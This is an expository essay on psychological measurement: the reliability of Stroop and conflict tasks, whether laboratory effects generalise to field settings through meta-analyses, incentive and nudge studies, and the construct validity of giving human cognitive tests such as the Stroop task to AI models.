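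The Stroop task was one of the more reliable ones. The flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the arrows around it, had intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.40 and 0.57. People respond faster to a large letter made of small letters than to the small letters themselves. This effect was highly robust, but its ICC was 0. An impulsiveness questionnaire given to the same students scored between 0.70 and 0.91 across its scales, so the students were not too alike or too careless to measure.

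The subtraction used to calculate the Stroop effect is part of the problem. Students' plain response times on matching words had ICCs of 0.77 and 0.72, higher than those of the Stroop effect, because some people are consistently faster than others. Subtracting removes this difference but leaves the measurement error. Researchers would gain little by using plain response times instead, since these mainly rank people by general speed, which is related to intelligence test scores and much else.

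Unreliable scores also hide relationships between tasks. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation is 0.3 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.18. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a researcher then needs 239 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, instead of the 84 needed with perfectly reliable measures.

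The Stroop and flanker tasks are both supposed to measure how well people ignore distractions, but their scores correlated at only 0.14. Correcting for unreliability raises this to 0.25. The corrected figure is rough, but it gives no reason to think that one ability largely determines performance on both tasks.

An experiment can find a shared process that correlations miss. Hedge and colleagues found almost no relationship between Stroop scores and how quickly people can cancel a response when they hear a tone. But when Frederick Verbruggen and his colleagues combined the two tasks in an experiment, people took longer to cancel a response if the word and ink color conflicted. This suggests that the two tasks share a process, even though people who are good at one need not be good at the other.

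### More trials and better tasks

The simplest way to reduce error is to collect more trials. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, give the error variance of a person's score as 2σ²/*L*, where σ is the standard deviation of that person's response times from trial to trial and *L* is the number of trials in each condition. Across many earlier studies, the standard deviation of people's true effects was typically only 0.13σ.

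If σ is 200 milliseconds, true effects have a standard deviation of 26 milliseconds and a variance of 676. With 36 trials in each condition, the error variance is 80,000 ÷ 36 = 2,222, and the reliability is 676 ÷ (676 + 2,222), or 0.23. With 240 trials in each condition, the reliability is 0.67, close to what Hedge and colleagues measured. A reliability of 0.8 would require about 950 trials in total.

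Kucina and colleagues put that last number at 420, but their formula for the number of trials does not follow from their definition of reliability. By that definition, 420 trials give a reliability of 0.64. Their other trial counts have the same error, so the counts they give for a reliability of 0.8 produce about 0.64, and those for 0.9 produce about 0.81. Their comparisons between tasks are still valid.

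The researchers tried to enlarge the differences between people by making the distracting information harder to ignore. In their flanker task, the arrows were large, close together and slightly shifted from trial to trial, so participants could not fix their eyes on the right spot in advance. In several tasks, a third of the trials required a second response based on the information participants had just tried to ignore. They also combined the Stroop task with the Simon task, in which a stimulus appears on the opposite side from the correct key. The table gives the total number of trials needed for a reliability of about 0.81.

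| Task | Trials |
|---|---|
| Standard flanker | 614 |
| Standard Stroop | 520 |
| Stroop with second responses | 199 |
| Stroop and Simon combined, with second responses | 122 |
| Redesigned flanker | 72 |

These versions looked like a video game with hidden enemies, but plain versions of two of the tasks worked about as well.

This is a large improvement, though Kucina and colleagues estimated reliability within a single session and expect retest reliability to be lower. They also did not test whether the scores predict anything. The second response may change what the task measures, because it stops participants from blurring their vision so as not to read the word. Blurring is a problem for the experimenter, but it is a sensible way to prevent distraction. Someone who stays sober by taking a route home that avoids shops selling alcohol is using a similar method.

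Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on reliability. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports a study in which people took 24 cognitive tests twice, including tests of attention control. Almost all of the scores were acceptably consistent within the first session, but consistency between sessions is a harder standard to meet. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing*, also from 2026, reanalysed Hedge and colleagues' data and another large dataset with a model that uses errors as well as response times. The model's estimates of how much conflict affected each person had typical retest correlations between 0.13 and 0.48, so better statistics do not seem to make the standard tasks reliable across sessions.

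### Do scores predict everyday self-control?

The other dataset came from a project by Ian Eisenberg and his colleagues, who published their main results in 2019. They gave 522 adults many self-control tasks and questionnaires, including the Stroop task, and tried to predict outcomes such as drinking, smoking, money problems and mental health. The questionnaires modestly predicted some of these outcomes, but the tasks predicted almost nothing.

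This makes a Stroop score a poor basis for predicting who will resist a drink, but it does not show that laboratory control and everyday self-control are unrelated. About 150 of the participants repeated the tests some months later, and the median reliability (ICC) was 0.31 for task scores and 0.67 for questionnaire scores. If the true correlation between some kind of control and heavy drinking were 0.3, and the measure of drinking had a reliability of 0.8, a task with a reliability of 0.31 would show a correlation of about 0.15, which accounts for 2 per cent of the variance in drinking.

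The comparison also favoured the questionnaires because participants reported their own drinking and smoking. People who like to present themselves as disciplined could do so both in the questionnaires and in these reports, but not in their reaction times, which the task measured directly.

Even a perfectly reliable Stroop score might predict little about whether someone saves money or gives up smoking. The task measures how people handle a conflict that lasts about a second, has a known correct answer and involves no temptation. Saving money or giving up smoking depends on habits, friends, income and whether the person wants to do it.

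### From Stroop trials to garden-path sentences

Researchers can test whether Stroop control extends beyond the Stroop task without ranking individuals. If conflict monitoring is a general mechanism, seeing a conflicting colour word should briefly sharpen attention and help people resolve the next conflict, whatever its kind. A garden-path sentence, which leads readers to a structure they then have to give up, is a good way to present that second conflict.

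In 2016 Nina Hsu and Jared Novick had 23 people listen to sentences such as "Put the frog on the napkin onto the box" while looking at a frog on a napkin, an empty napkin and a box. After a conflicting Stroop trial, participants looked more at the box and made fewer mistakes in moving the frog. An earlier study with 41 people had found an effect in the other direction, with garden-path sentences helping on the next conflicting Stroop trial. Two later studies with more people tried to repeat that earlier one. One, with 132 people, found the benefit in accuracy but not in speed, and the other, with 93, found that the Stroop effect grew.

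Linguists at University College London suspected that the effect came from the pictures. An empty napkin competes with the box for the viewer's attention, so a conflicting Stroop trial might help people choose between objects without helping them parse the sentence. In *Trial-Level and Contiguous Syntactic Adaptation* (2024), they reported four experiments without pictures, with 562 participants in all. Participants read sentences one word at a time in the first two experiments and as a whole in the third. The fourth used Hsu and Novick's sentences, again presented one word at a time. Every experiment produced a Stroop effect and a garden-path effect, but the garden-path effect was never smaller after a conflicting Stroop trial. In the third experiment, people read both kinds of sentence slightly more slowly after a conflicting trial, which is not what conflict monitoring predicts.

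The London researchers also reported overwhelming support for no carry-over, based on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. This overstates the evidence, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, and in three of the four experiments the rival hypothesis allowed for carry-over several times larger than the garden-path effect itself. Their estimates of the size of the carry-over are more informative. All four were close to zero, but the range of plausible values in the first experiment still included a garden-path effect roughly 40 per cent smaller after a conflicting trial. Together, the experiments make a large carry-over in reading unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

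They also checked whether people with small Stroop effects had small garden-path effects, and found no correlation. This is very weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because most of the Stroop scores came from 72 practice trials, and by the calculation above such scores have a reliability of about 0.23. If the garden-path scores were no more reliable, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.12.

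Patra, Kirkwood and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in how cognitive control modulates sentence processing*, measured individuals better by combining scores from three control tasks. They also had a journal review their plan before they collected the main data. Their 104 participants showed no carry-over from Stroop trials to reading, either with sentences like the one about the frog or with sentences such as "The fox was chased by the rabbit", which conflict with what people know about animals. But people with better control scores answered more of the comprehension questions correctly. Control may help people more when they choose an answer than while they read.

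Hasshim and Kukona (2024), in *Linking cognitive control to language comprehension*, found contrary evidence. They reasoned that the effect of one Stroop trial may fade before the reader reaches the difficult word, which came about three seconds later in the London experiments. So they scattered sentences through a long series of Stroop trials in which three quarters of the words either conflicted or matched. Participants moved objects on a screen with a mouse, and those who saw mostly conflicting words steered less towards the wrong place. In the second experiment, participants read each sentence before using the display, and the garden-path effect on reading times was also smaller for those who saw mostly conflicting words.

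That last result is hard to explain by the pictures alone. It may depend on the task, since participants knew they would have to act on each sentence. A series full of conflicting words could also make people more careful in general. The evidence is against a reliable benefit from a single Stroop trial, at least in reading, but people who expect frequent conflict may still read difficult sentences differently.

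### What would settle the question

Researchers should measure Stroop scores properly before testing whether they predict anything about individuals. They could give about 400 people several versions of the task, with several hundred trials of each, on three occasions a month apart. Every word should appear equally often in every colour, so that nobody gains by learning the pairings. The researchers should also measure reading speed separately. They could then estimate what the versions have in common and compare it with behaviour that participants do not report themselves, such as spending records or, with permission, how often they pick up their phones after agreeing not to.

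If the shared score ranked people consistently but predicted none of these outcomes, unreliable measurement could not explain the failure, and psychologists should stop calling the score a measure of self-control. A moderate correlation would mean that earlier studies missed a real relationship because their scores were too noisy.

To answer the question about sentences, researchers would need a different experiment that uses the same sentences throughout. They would vary whether one Stroop trial or a long series precedes each sentence, whether most of the words conflict, and whether participants see pictures and have to act. They would need enough participants to detect a 10 or 20 per cent reduction in the garden-path effect. If a benefit appeared only with pictures, it would support the London researchers' explanation. If it appeared in plain reading after a series of mostly conflicting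 words, and only for the garden-path sentences, it would be good evidence that people use the same kind of control for colours and for grammar.

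## Do laboratory effects hold in the field?

The Stroop effect is robust in the laboratory, but critics of artificial tasks say that such effects may not occur outside it. The most direct test is to compare laboratory measurements of an effect with measurements of the same effect in field settings such as schools, factories and shops. Mook argued that some experiments only test a theory, and the comparison matters less for these.

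### From 38 comparisons to 217

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, drew on 21 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies on the same question) that gave separate averages for laboratory and field studies. Together, these provided 38 comparisons. The table gives seven of them in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means that two groups differ by half a standard deviation.

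| Topic | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Working less hard in a group | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ingratiation and how people rate the flatterer | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Aggressive personality and aggression | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Age and mastery of job training | −0.61 | −0.52 |
| Expecting the right kind of test, essay tests | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Expecting the right kind of test, recognition tests | −0.07 | 0.28 |

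The correlation between laboratory and field effects across all 38 comparisons was 0.73. Anderson and colleagues concluded that psychologists had been discovering "truth, not triviality" in the laboratory.

The last two rows, which are the closest to cognitive psychology, cover research on whether students remember more when they have prepared for the kind of test they get. Students did remember more on essay tests, though the benefit was about half as large in classrooms as in the laboratory. On recognition tests, such as multiple choice, only the classroom studies found a benefit. The row on aggressive personality shows a different problem. Students in a laboratory tend to be alike, so differences in personality have less effect there.

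Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was 0.64, or 0.71 without one extreme case. The table gives his results by subfield, also without that case.

| Subfield | Comparisons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 |
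| Personality | 22 | 0.83 |
| Research methods and statistics | 19 | 0.61 |
| Consumer psychology | 7 | 0.59 |
| Education | 7 | 0.71 |
| Human experimental psychology | 5 | 0.61 |
| Developmental psychology | 3 | −0.82 |

Without industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. The correlation for social psychology is also fragile, since adding back the one extreme case lowers it from 0.53 to 0.29.

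In 30 comparisons, the field effect was in the opposite direction to the laboratory effect. Of these, 21 were from social psychology and two were from workplace psychology.

### Why a high correlation can hide large differences

A correlation measures whether the effects that are larger in the laboratory also tend to be larger in the field. Laboratory and field effects can be correlated even when they differ in size, as three invented pairs show.

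| Effect | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The correlation is 1, but each field effect is only a quarter as large as the corresponding laboratory effect. If the field effects were −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation would still be 1, although effect A would have reversed.

Mitchell found large differences between the sizes of effects in the laboratory and in the field. On a scale where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.5 is a large one, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect of 0.17. The average difference was only 0.01 because increases and decreases cancelled out. An organisation that relied on a typical laboratory result could easily get twice the expected effect or none.

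The correlation also depends on how much effects vary from topic to topic. Suppose field effects differ from laboratory effects by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the laboratory effects have a standard deviation of 0.30, the correlation will be 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 0.15, it will be 0.71, although laboratory effects predict each field effect just as accurately. Workplace psychologists had studied many more large effects than social psychologists had. This probably explains part of their higher correlation, but not all of it, because their laboratory and field results were also closer together on most topics.

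The correlation between laboratory and field effects across topics depends partly on how each topic is worded. For example, older trainees learned less in both the laboratory and the field, so both effects are negative. If the topic were the effect of being young, the same finding would give two positive effects. If every topic in Anderson and colleagues' list is worded so that its laboratory effect is positive, the correlation drops from about 0.73 to about 0.56.

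Sign changes are easier to interpret, but some are probably due to chance. If an effect is 0.05 on Mitchell's scale in both settings and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the two estimates will have opposite signs about 27 per cent of the time. In Mitchell's data, 23 per cent of small laboratory effects changed sign, compared with 3 per cent of large ones. Social psychologists had studied mostly small effects, so their 21 reversals are weaker evidence against the laboratory than they appear.

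### Experiments run in both places

The studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways besides setting, so Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, looked for laboratory experiments that researchers had deliberately paired with field experiments. They started with about 80 papers, mostly in economics and political science, and kept 12 pairs. In one pair, Canadian students in a laboratory and temporary workers in Burkina Faso could take a bribe under different wages and levels of monitoring. In another, people competed at computer mazes in the laboratory and at running races on a playground.

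The lab and field experiments measured outcomes in units that can't be converted into each other, such as mazes solved and running times, so Coppock and Green compared the order of the effects. The rank correlation between lab and field across 21 effects was 0.73, which is surprisingly high because the typical experiment had only about 40 people in each condition, making the estimates noisy. But one of the 12 pairs of studies, on newspapers and political knowledge, had 17 outcomes, and Coppock and Green counted only one. Counting all 17 lowers the correlation to 0.56, though it also gives that pair a lot of weight.

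They also show how misleading such a figure could be if researchers do not report every result. In an invented set of eight laboratory-field pairs, the correlation is 0.14, but it rises to 0.76 if researchers leave two of the pairs unpublished. Researchers designed most of the real field experiments to confirm or challenge a known laboratory result, and a striking match or failure may have been easier to publish than a result in between.

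Field experiments also have problems with generality. Tan, Zhao and Zizzo (2025), in *Inference from field and laboratory experiments in economics*, studied how far economists' claims go beyond their samples. An earlier version, *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments* (2023), describes how they checked 520 papers from 21 journals. They compared the people in each experiment with those the claim covered by profession, age, gender and country, and checked whether the experiment and the claim involved the same kind of good, such as money or health. For example, one team tested a way of paying primary school teachers in Uganda and drew a conclusion about public services in general.

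Only about one in five field experiments matched its claims on three or more of the five points. This figure is too low, because many papers gave too little information about age or gender, and Tan and colleagues counted these as failures to match. But even leaving those two points out, only about one in ten of the most natural field experiments matched on profession, country and type of good together. The claims may still be right, since hunger probably affects people in Shanghai much as it does elsewhere, but economists who leave the laboratory still have to generalise, usually without testing whether they can.

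### Bonuses that people can lose

One laboratory effect that seems to vanish in the field is that people work harder to avoid a penalty than to earn a bonus. An employer can offer workers 25 cents for each puzzle they solve, up to 100, or give them $25 in advance and take back 25 cents for each puzzle short of 100. The two contracts pay the same for the same work, but many behavioural scientists expect the second to make people work harder, because losing money feels worse than failing to gain it. In one student experiment described by IZA World of Labor, people worked at 57 per cent of maximum productivity for a bonus and 74 per cent under the threat of a penalty.

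*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined 26 experiments of this kind. The table gives the average gain in productivity, in standard deviations, from framing the pay as a loss.

| Setting | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory-style task outside the laboratory | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
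| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

The field studies included factory workers, teachers and car dealers, some of whom worked under the contracts for months. People doing their real jobs ignored the wording of a contract, while students doing a dull task for less than an hour responded to it. This difference is a strong example for critics of artificial tasks.

But publication bias could produce the same table. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 everywhere. The median laboratory experiment had 114 participants. With 57 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.19, so an observed effect must be at least 0.37 to be statistically significant. Only about 8 per cent of such experiments would find an effect that large. If journals published only those, the average published laboratory effect would be about 0.45. A field experiment with 5,000 people in each group would nearly always reach significance,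 so the average published field effect would be close to 0.1. A reader would wrongly conclude that the effect shrinks by more than three quarters outside the laboratory.

Ferraro and Tracy found signs of such a bias. The smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, as they would if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies and adds them back, reduced the average laboratory effect from 0.33 to 0.02. The correction is rough, and the corrected average could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.23.

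They then ran their own, larger laboratory experiment, in which 268 students counted the ones in grids of ones and zeros. Each student worked for four minutes under each contract, in random order. Students could also press a button to take a 20-second break that paid 30 cents, because people at work usually have something else they could be doing. In most earlier laboratory experiments, participants had nothing to do but the task.

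Students completed an average of 30.2 grids when the pay was framed as a loss and 29.3 when it was framed as a gain, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment was still artificial, with students doing a pointless task in a university laboratory, but the effect was only about a third of the earlier laboratory average. If 0.12 is right, about two thirds of the gap between laboratory and field came from weak experiments and selective publication rather than artificiality.

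Ferraro and Tracy suggest that these two faults may explain the whole gap. This goes a little beyond their data, because one experiment cannot measure the effect precisely enough to tell whether it is larger than in the field. The break button may also have reduced the effect by making the task more lifelike, which is the explanation critics would give.

There is also evidence that the contract can fail for reasons a counting task would not reveal. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses before or after the sales period. Prepaying the bonuses seems to have reduced performance, though the estimates are imprecise. This may be partly because the fear of losing a bonus encouraged dealers to game the bonus scheme, which a student counting ones has few ways to do.

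Whether workers can choose their contract may also matter. When the students in Ferraro and Tracy's experiment could choose, only 22 per cent picked the contract framed as a loss, and nearly all of the productivity gain came from those students. An employer who offered only that contract might lose the other workers to a competitor.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Researchers can measure publication bias much better when they have every result, including the disappointing ones. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained such a record from two American "nudge units", teams that help government agencies influence people's behaviour through small changes such as a clearer letter or a reminder. The record covered 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, including a trial that used a postcard to encourage people to repair their homes.

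In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the difference. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while government agencies mostly sent letters and emails.

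DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 draft gives more detail on how the bias arose. The median academic trial had 484 people receiving each nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units. Among the academic trials, results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance were more than four times as common as results just short of it, while the nudge units' results had no such jump. In the draft, DellaVigna and Linos attributed the full difference to publication bias, so the exact share depends on the statistical model. The nudge units also did not repeat the academics' interventions exactly, and no model can fully correct for that.

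The comparison is between published trials and a complete record, not strictly between laboratory and field. It shows that published effects can shrink by more than four fifths without a move from laboratory to field. A drop of that size between a famous experiment and its first field test is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory setting was the cause.

Selective publication mainly inflates averages, so it can't fully explain why results vary between settings. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the same nudge can have very different effects in different places. One well-known nudge makes an option the default, so that people get it unless they choose something else. When researchers tested one default on 11 groups of participants, it had a clear effect in ten, but the size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9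 standard deviations. In another study, people given a prearranged colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to make their own.

Published studies of nudges in general give an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but three ways of correcting for publication bias reduce it to −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. The effects also vary widely, and 95 per cent of them should fall between −0.92 and 1.08. If they follow a bell curve, more than 40 per cent are negative. This range covers many different nudges, so it overstates how much a single nudge would vary between two hospitals, for example. Even so, an average close to zero could include some nudges that work well and others that do harm. If researchers knew which characteristics of people caused the variation, they could adjust for them with Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, but Szaszi and colleagues report that experts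 still cannot reliably predict where a nudge will work.

### Missing evidence on cognitive tasks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns social behaviour, work or public policy. Mitchell's collection contains only five comparisons from human experimental psychology, the category closest to research on attention, memory and reading. With five pairs, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to nearly 1.

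Some laboratory effects have no obvious equivalent in the field. People rarely have to name the ink colour of a word in everyday life, so a field study of the Stroop effect would need another task in which people have to ignore something they have learned to read or recognise. If the new task produced no effect, researchers could not tell whether the process was absent or they had chosen a poor task.

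Memory is easier to study outside the laboratory. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1968 experiment in which people memorised words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box with flashing coloured lights. They recalled more when tested in the same conditions. In 1975 Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley found the same pattern with scuba divers, who recalled words learned underwater better when they were underwater again. The divers were in a familiar setting, but people don't normally memorise lists of words on a dive.

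Anderson and colleagues' topics were also not a random sample, since they included only those with enough laboratory and field studies to justify a meta-analysis. They acknowledge that such topics tend to be successful lines of research. An effect that never appeared outside one laboratory would probably not attract enough field studies to be included. This selection makes laboratory research look better than it is. Publication bias among small laboratory studies has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which influence is larger. Brunswik's criticism of psychologists who generalise from a few hand-picked faces also applies to generalising from these topics.

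### A decisive comparison

A better test would start with a list of all laboratory effects published in, say, the past ten years. Researchers would draw 50 at random, with a fixed share from each of attention, memory and reading. Before collecting any data, they would name a target setting for each effect and write down how they planned to measure it there. Journals would agree in advance to publish all 50 results.

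Researchers should recruit one group of people for each effect and randomly assign them to the laboratory or the field. Otherwise, different results might reflect differences between students and other people rather than between the settings. One team in Coppock and Green's review tried random assignment, but different kinds of people turned up for the two experiments, so researchers would also need to follow up those who dropped out.

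When an experiment moves to the field, the place, people, treatment and outcome measure usually all change together. Coppock and Green suggest treating these as four separate features, each with a lab and a field version, which gives 16 possible experiments. They found no study that had systematically changed one feature while keeping the others the same, though Ceci and Bronfenbrenner's cupcake experiment came close. Running all 16 would show, for instance, whether an effect shrinks in the field because people are in a familiar place or because the researchers measured something different.

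Such a study would need a large sample. If an effect were 0.2 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.1 in the field, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer for tasks in which each person completes every condition many times, as in most reading experiments. Cognitive psychologists are therefore in a better position to run this test than the social psychologists who have supplied most of the evidence so far.

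The researchers should report the change in each effect with its margin of error, not just a correlation across all 50. If most effects stayed about the same size when only the place changed, critics would have to give up the general claim that laboratory results hold only in laboratories. If memory and reading effects regularly shrank by half or more, even with the same people and materials, defenders could no longer assume that artificiality is harmless until proven otherwise.

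## Do tests built for people measure the same thing in AI models?

An experiment that moves from a laboratory to a factory still has human participants, but researchers now also give laboratory tasks, such as the Stroop task and garden-path sentences, to AI models. Some want to know what the models can do, and others how they work. Because models often make mistakes that look human, researchers may describe the results in human terms, saying that a model has poor attention or failed to reanalyse a sentence. Whether those terms fit is a question of construct validity.

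### A participant that can start again

Reading a garden-path sentence once affects how a person reads it again, so experimenters need other people or other sentences for the control condition. A researcher with a copy of a language model can give it the sentence without the comma, reset it to exactly the same starting state, and then give it the sentence with the comma. Nothing carries over between the two runs, and the model does not get tired, improve with practice or drop out, so many of Campbell and Stanley's threats to internal validity do not apply.

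Researchers can also change a model's internal workings, for example by switching off part of it for one trial and restoring it for the next. Neuropsychologists studying people have to rely on unplanned injuries instead.

These advantages mostly apply to open models, whose internal values anyone can download. Companies run many of the most capable models on their own servers and seldom reveal the training data. They may also update a model without telling the people testing it, which can make a result impossible to repeat a few months later.

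Rerunning a model also does not improve external validity. Ten thousand runs measure one model very precisely, but they are like ten thousand trials with one person. Testing 24 models helps less than testing 24 people would, because many of the models come from the same few companies and were trained on much the same text.

### Familiar questions and fragile answers

Bever's sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with an explanation of why it misleads readers. A model may have learned that explanation along with the sentence, a problem called contamination. Psychologists can look for participants who have never seen the sentence, but they would struggle to find a model that hasn't.

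Models can also react strongly to small changes in a prompt that people would hardly notice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. In other work, changes as small as adding spaces or reordering examples have shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

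Testing a model with one wording is therefore as risky as testing people with one sentence or one film of a robber. Suppose a model's accuracy varies across equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a researcher estimates the model's average accuracy from one wording, the standard error is at least 20 points, even with a million images. With 25 randomly chosen wordings, the part of the error due to wording falls to 4 points.

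Lin combines Cook and Campbell's four kinds of validity with the standards that psychologists use for questionnaires and ability tests. The table shows how three of the threats in this framework apply to the tasks discussed here.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Contamination | The model repeats a textbook's explanation of a garden-path sentence |
| Mechanistic substitution (another process produces the answer) | The model runs a program that reads the colours of the pixels, so the written word never interferes |
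| Architectural artefact (the model's design favours certain answers) | The model tends to choose whichever option comes first |

How much these threats matter depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to sort newspaper articles by topic mainly needs to know that it does so accurately. Someone who says a model has poor attention also needs evidence that the test score measures attention in a model. Lin sets the highest standard for claims that a model shows how human minds work, because these require evidence that we can learn about people's internal processes from the model's.

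### Long lists of coloured words

Patel, Wang and Fan ran the best-known Stroop test of AI models, reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (preprint 2025, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026). They showed two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images containing one to forty words and asked for either the words or their ink colours.

When every word conflicted with its ink, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the ink colours correctly with five words, 57 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with forty, according to the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy stayed high with up to twenty words but was 24 per cent with forty. In lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero. Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that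 GPT-4o scored 1 per cent with twenty and forty words, which probably refers to the mixed lists.

The models were almost perfect when strings of the letter X replaced the words, so they could evidently see the colours, keep their place in the list and follow the instruction. But using Xs removes the word as well as the conflict between word and colour, as the coloured squares did in Stroop's own experiment. So Patel and his colleagues also tested neutral office words. The models made errors on these too, so some of the difficulty may come from having any readable word in the image.

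When the researchers gave Claude a ten-word image with no instructions, it recognised the Stroop task but named only seven of the ten colours correctly. Claude had presumably read a great deal about the task, but this contamination did not help much because it still had to identify the colours in a new image.

Patel and his colleagues blame the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes each word by drawing on the other words it has access to, giving some more weight than others. Engineers call this weighting "attention", but the name is no evidence that it does the same job as human attention. Patel argues that the weighting can reduce the written word's influence but cannot enforce a rule to ignore the word.

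That explanation goes well beyond what the accuracy scores show. People given conflicting words usually slow down but still answer correctly, whereas these models gave wrong answers. The two effects may have different causes, even if both reflect much more training in reading than in naming colours.

### Switching off part of a model

In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Xiaoyang Hu looked for the cause inside a model. Hu tested 13 open models on images of two coloured words, and two of the larger ones named every colour correctly. In a small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of internal features that were more active on the second word when both words conflicted with their ink. The table shows how often the model got a conflicting second word wrong before and after Hu switched these features off.

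| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Matches its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicts with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Switching the features off hardly affected the model's answers when the second word matched its ink color. The model therefore seems to contain something that helps it name the ink color when the word conflicts with it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers have no such control, although the control might still fail over a long list.

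The features' role is less clear. A model that had started reading the words instead of naming their colours would still be right whenever the two matched, so correct answers on those trials cannot show that turning the features off impaired only its handling of conflict. With the features off, the model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so the features may just help it keep track of the instruction.

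The difference between the rows before the change, 17.5 against 2.5 per cent, looks like conflict adaptation, and 12 of the 13 models showed a similar pattern. But Hu points out that in models the first conflict may clarify the task rather than sharpen attention. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink, but if the ink is blue and the model answers "blue", its answer becomes an example of the correct rule.

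### How much the wording matters

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a better control than strings of X. They scrambled the letters of each colour word, which removed its meaning but kept much of its appearance. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, picked the right ink colour for about 20 per cent of the conflicting words and 78 per cent of the scrambled ones. The word's meaning, or at least its familiar spelling, evidently affected the model's answers.

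They also showed how much a result can depend on the wording of the question. When they asked only for the ink colour, the open model Qwen2-VL-7B correctly named 60 per cent of the ink colours that conflicted with the written word. A longer instruction that told it to ignore the word lowered this to 31 per cent. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. A researcher using only one wording could have concluded that the model usually fails the Stroop task or that it has almost mastered it.

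Teker and colleagues asked several other models only "What color is the word in this image?", which they chose because it is ambiguous. A model that answers "blue" when the word "blue" appears in red ink may therefore have interpreted the question as asking about the word's meaning, rather than failed to suppress that meaning.

Newer models may still have the problem. The journal's release mentions similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) puts the question inside the image with the conflicting words, and argues that models' improving scores on colour tests do not mean they have overcome the Stroop effect. De Langis (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reports that reasoning before answering often does not fully make up for a model's weak control of attention. However, none of these results comes from the most capable models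 of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do now.

### Does running code defeat the test?

Some of the models Patel's team studied occasionally wrote and ran a program to find the colours, and when they did, they tended to get everything right. Patel told Dolan that any strategy that avoids having to suppress the word "defeats the purpose of the Stroop task". People can cheat too, for example by blurring their vision, and a psychologist would throw out their results.

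But many AI systems come with tools for running code, and their users care whether the answer is right. A person who uses a calculator has still worked out the bill. Jennifer Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, describes a broader version of this dispute, in which researchers disagree about whether to give people and models identical tests or adapt the tests to each, and whether a model must solve a problem as people do to count as having the ability.

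Both sides can be right because their claims are about different things. Patel claims that a transformer has trouble following an instruction that goes against a strong habit. A test of that claim has to forbid code, because a program that measures colours has no habit of reading to overcome. But a company that wants to know whether an AI system can report the colours in a long chart should test it with all its tools. The headline "AI fails classic attention test" blurs this distinction.

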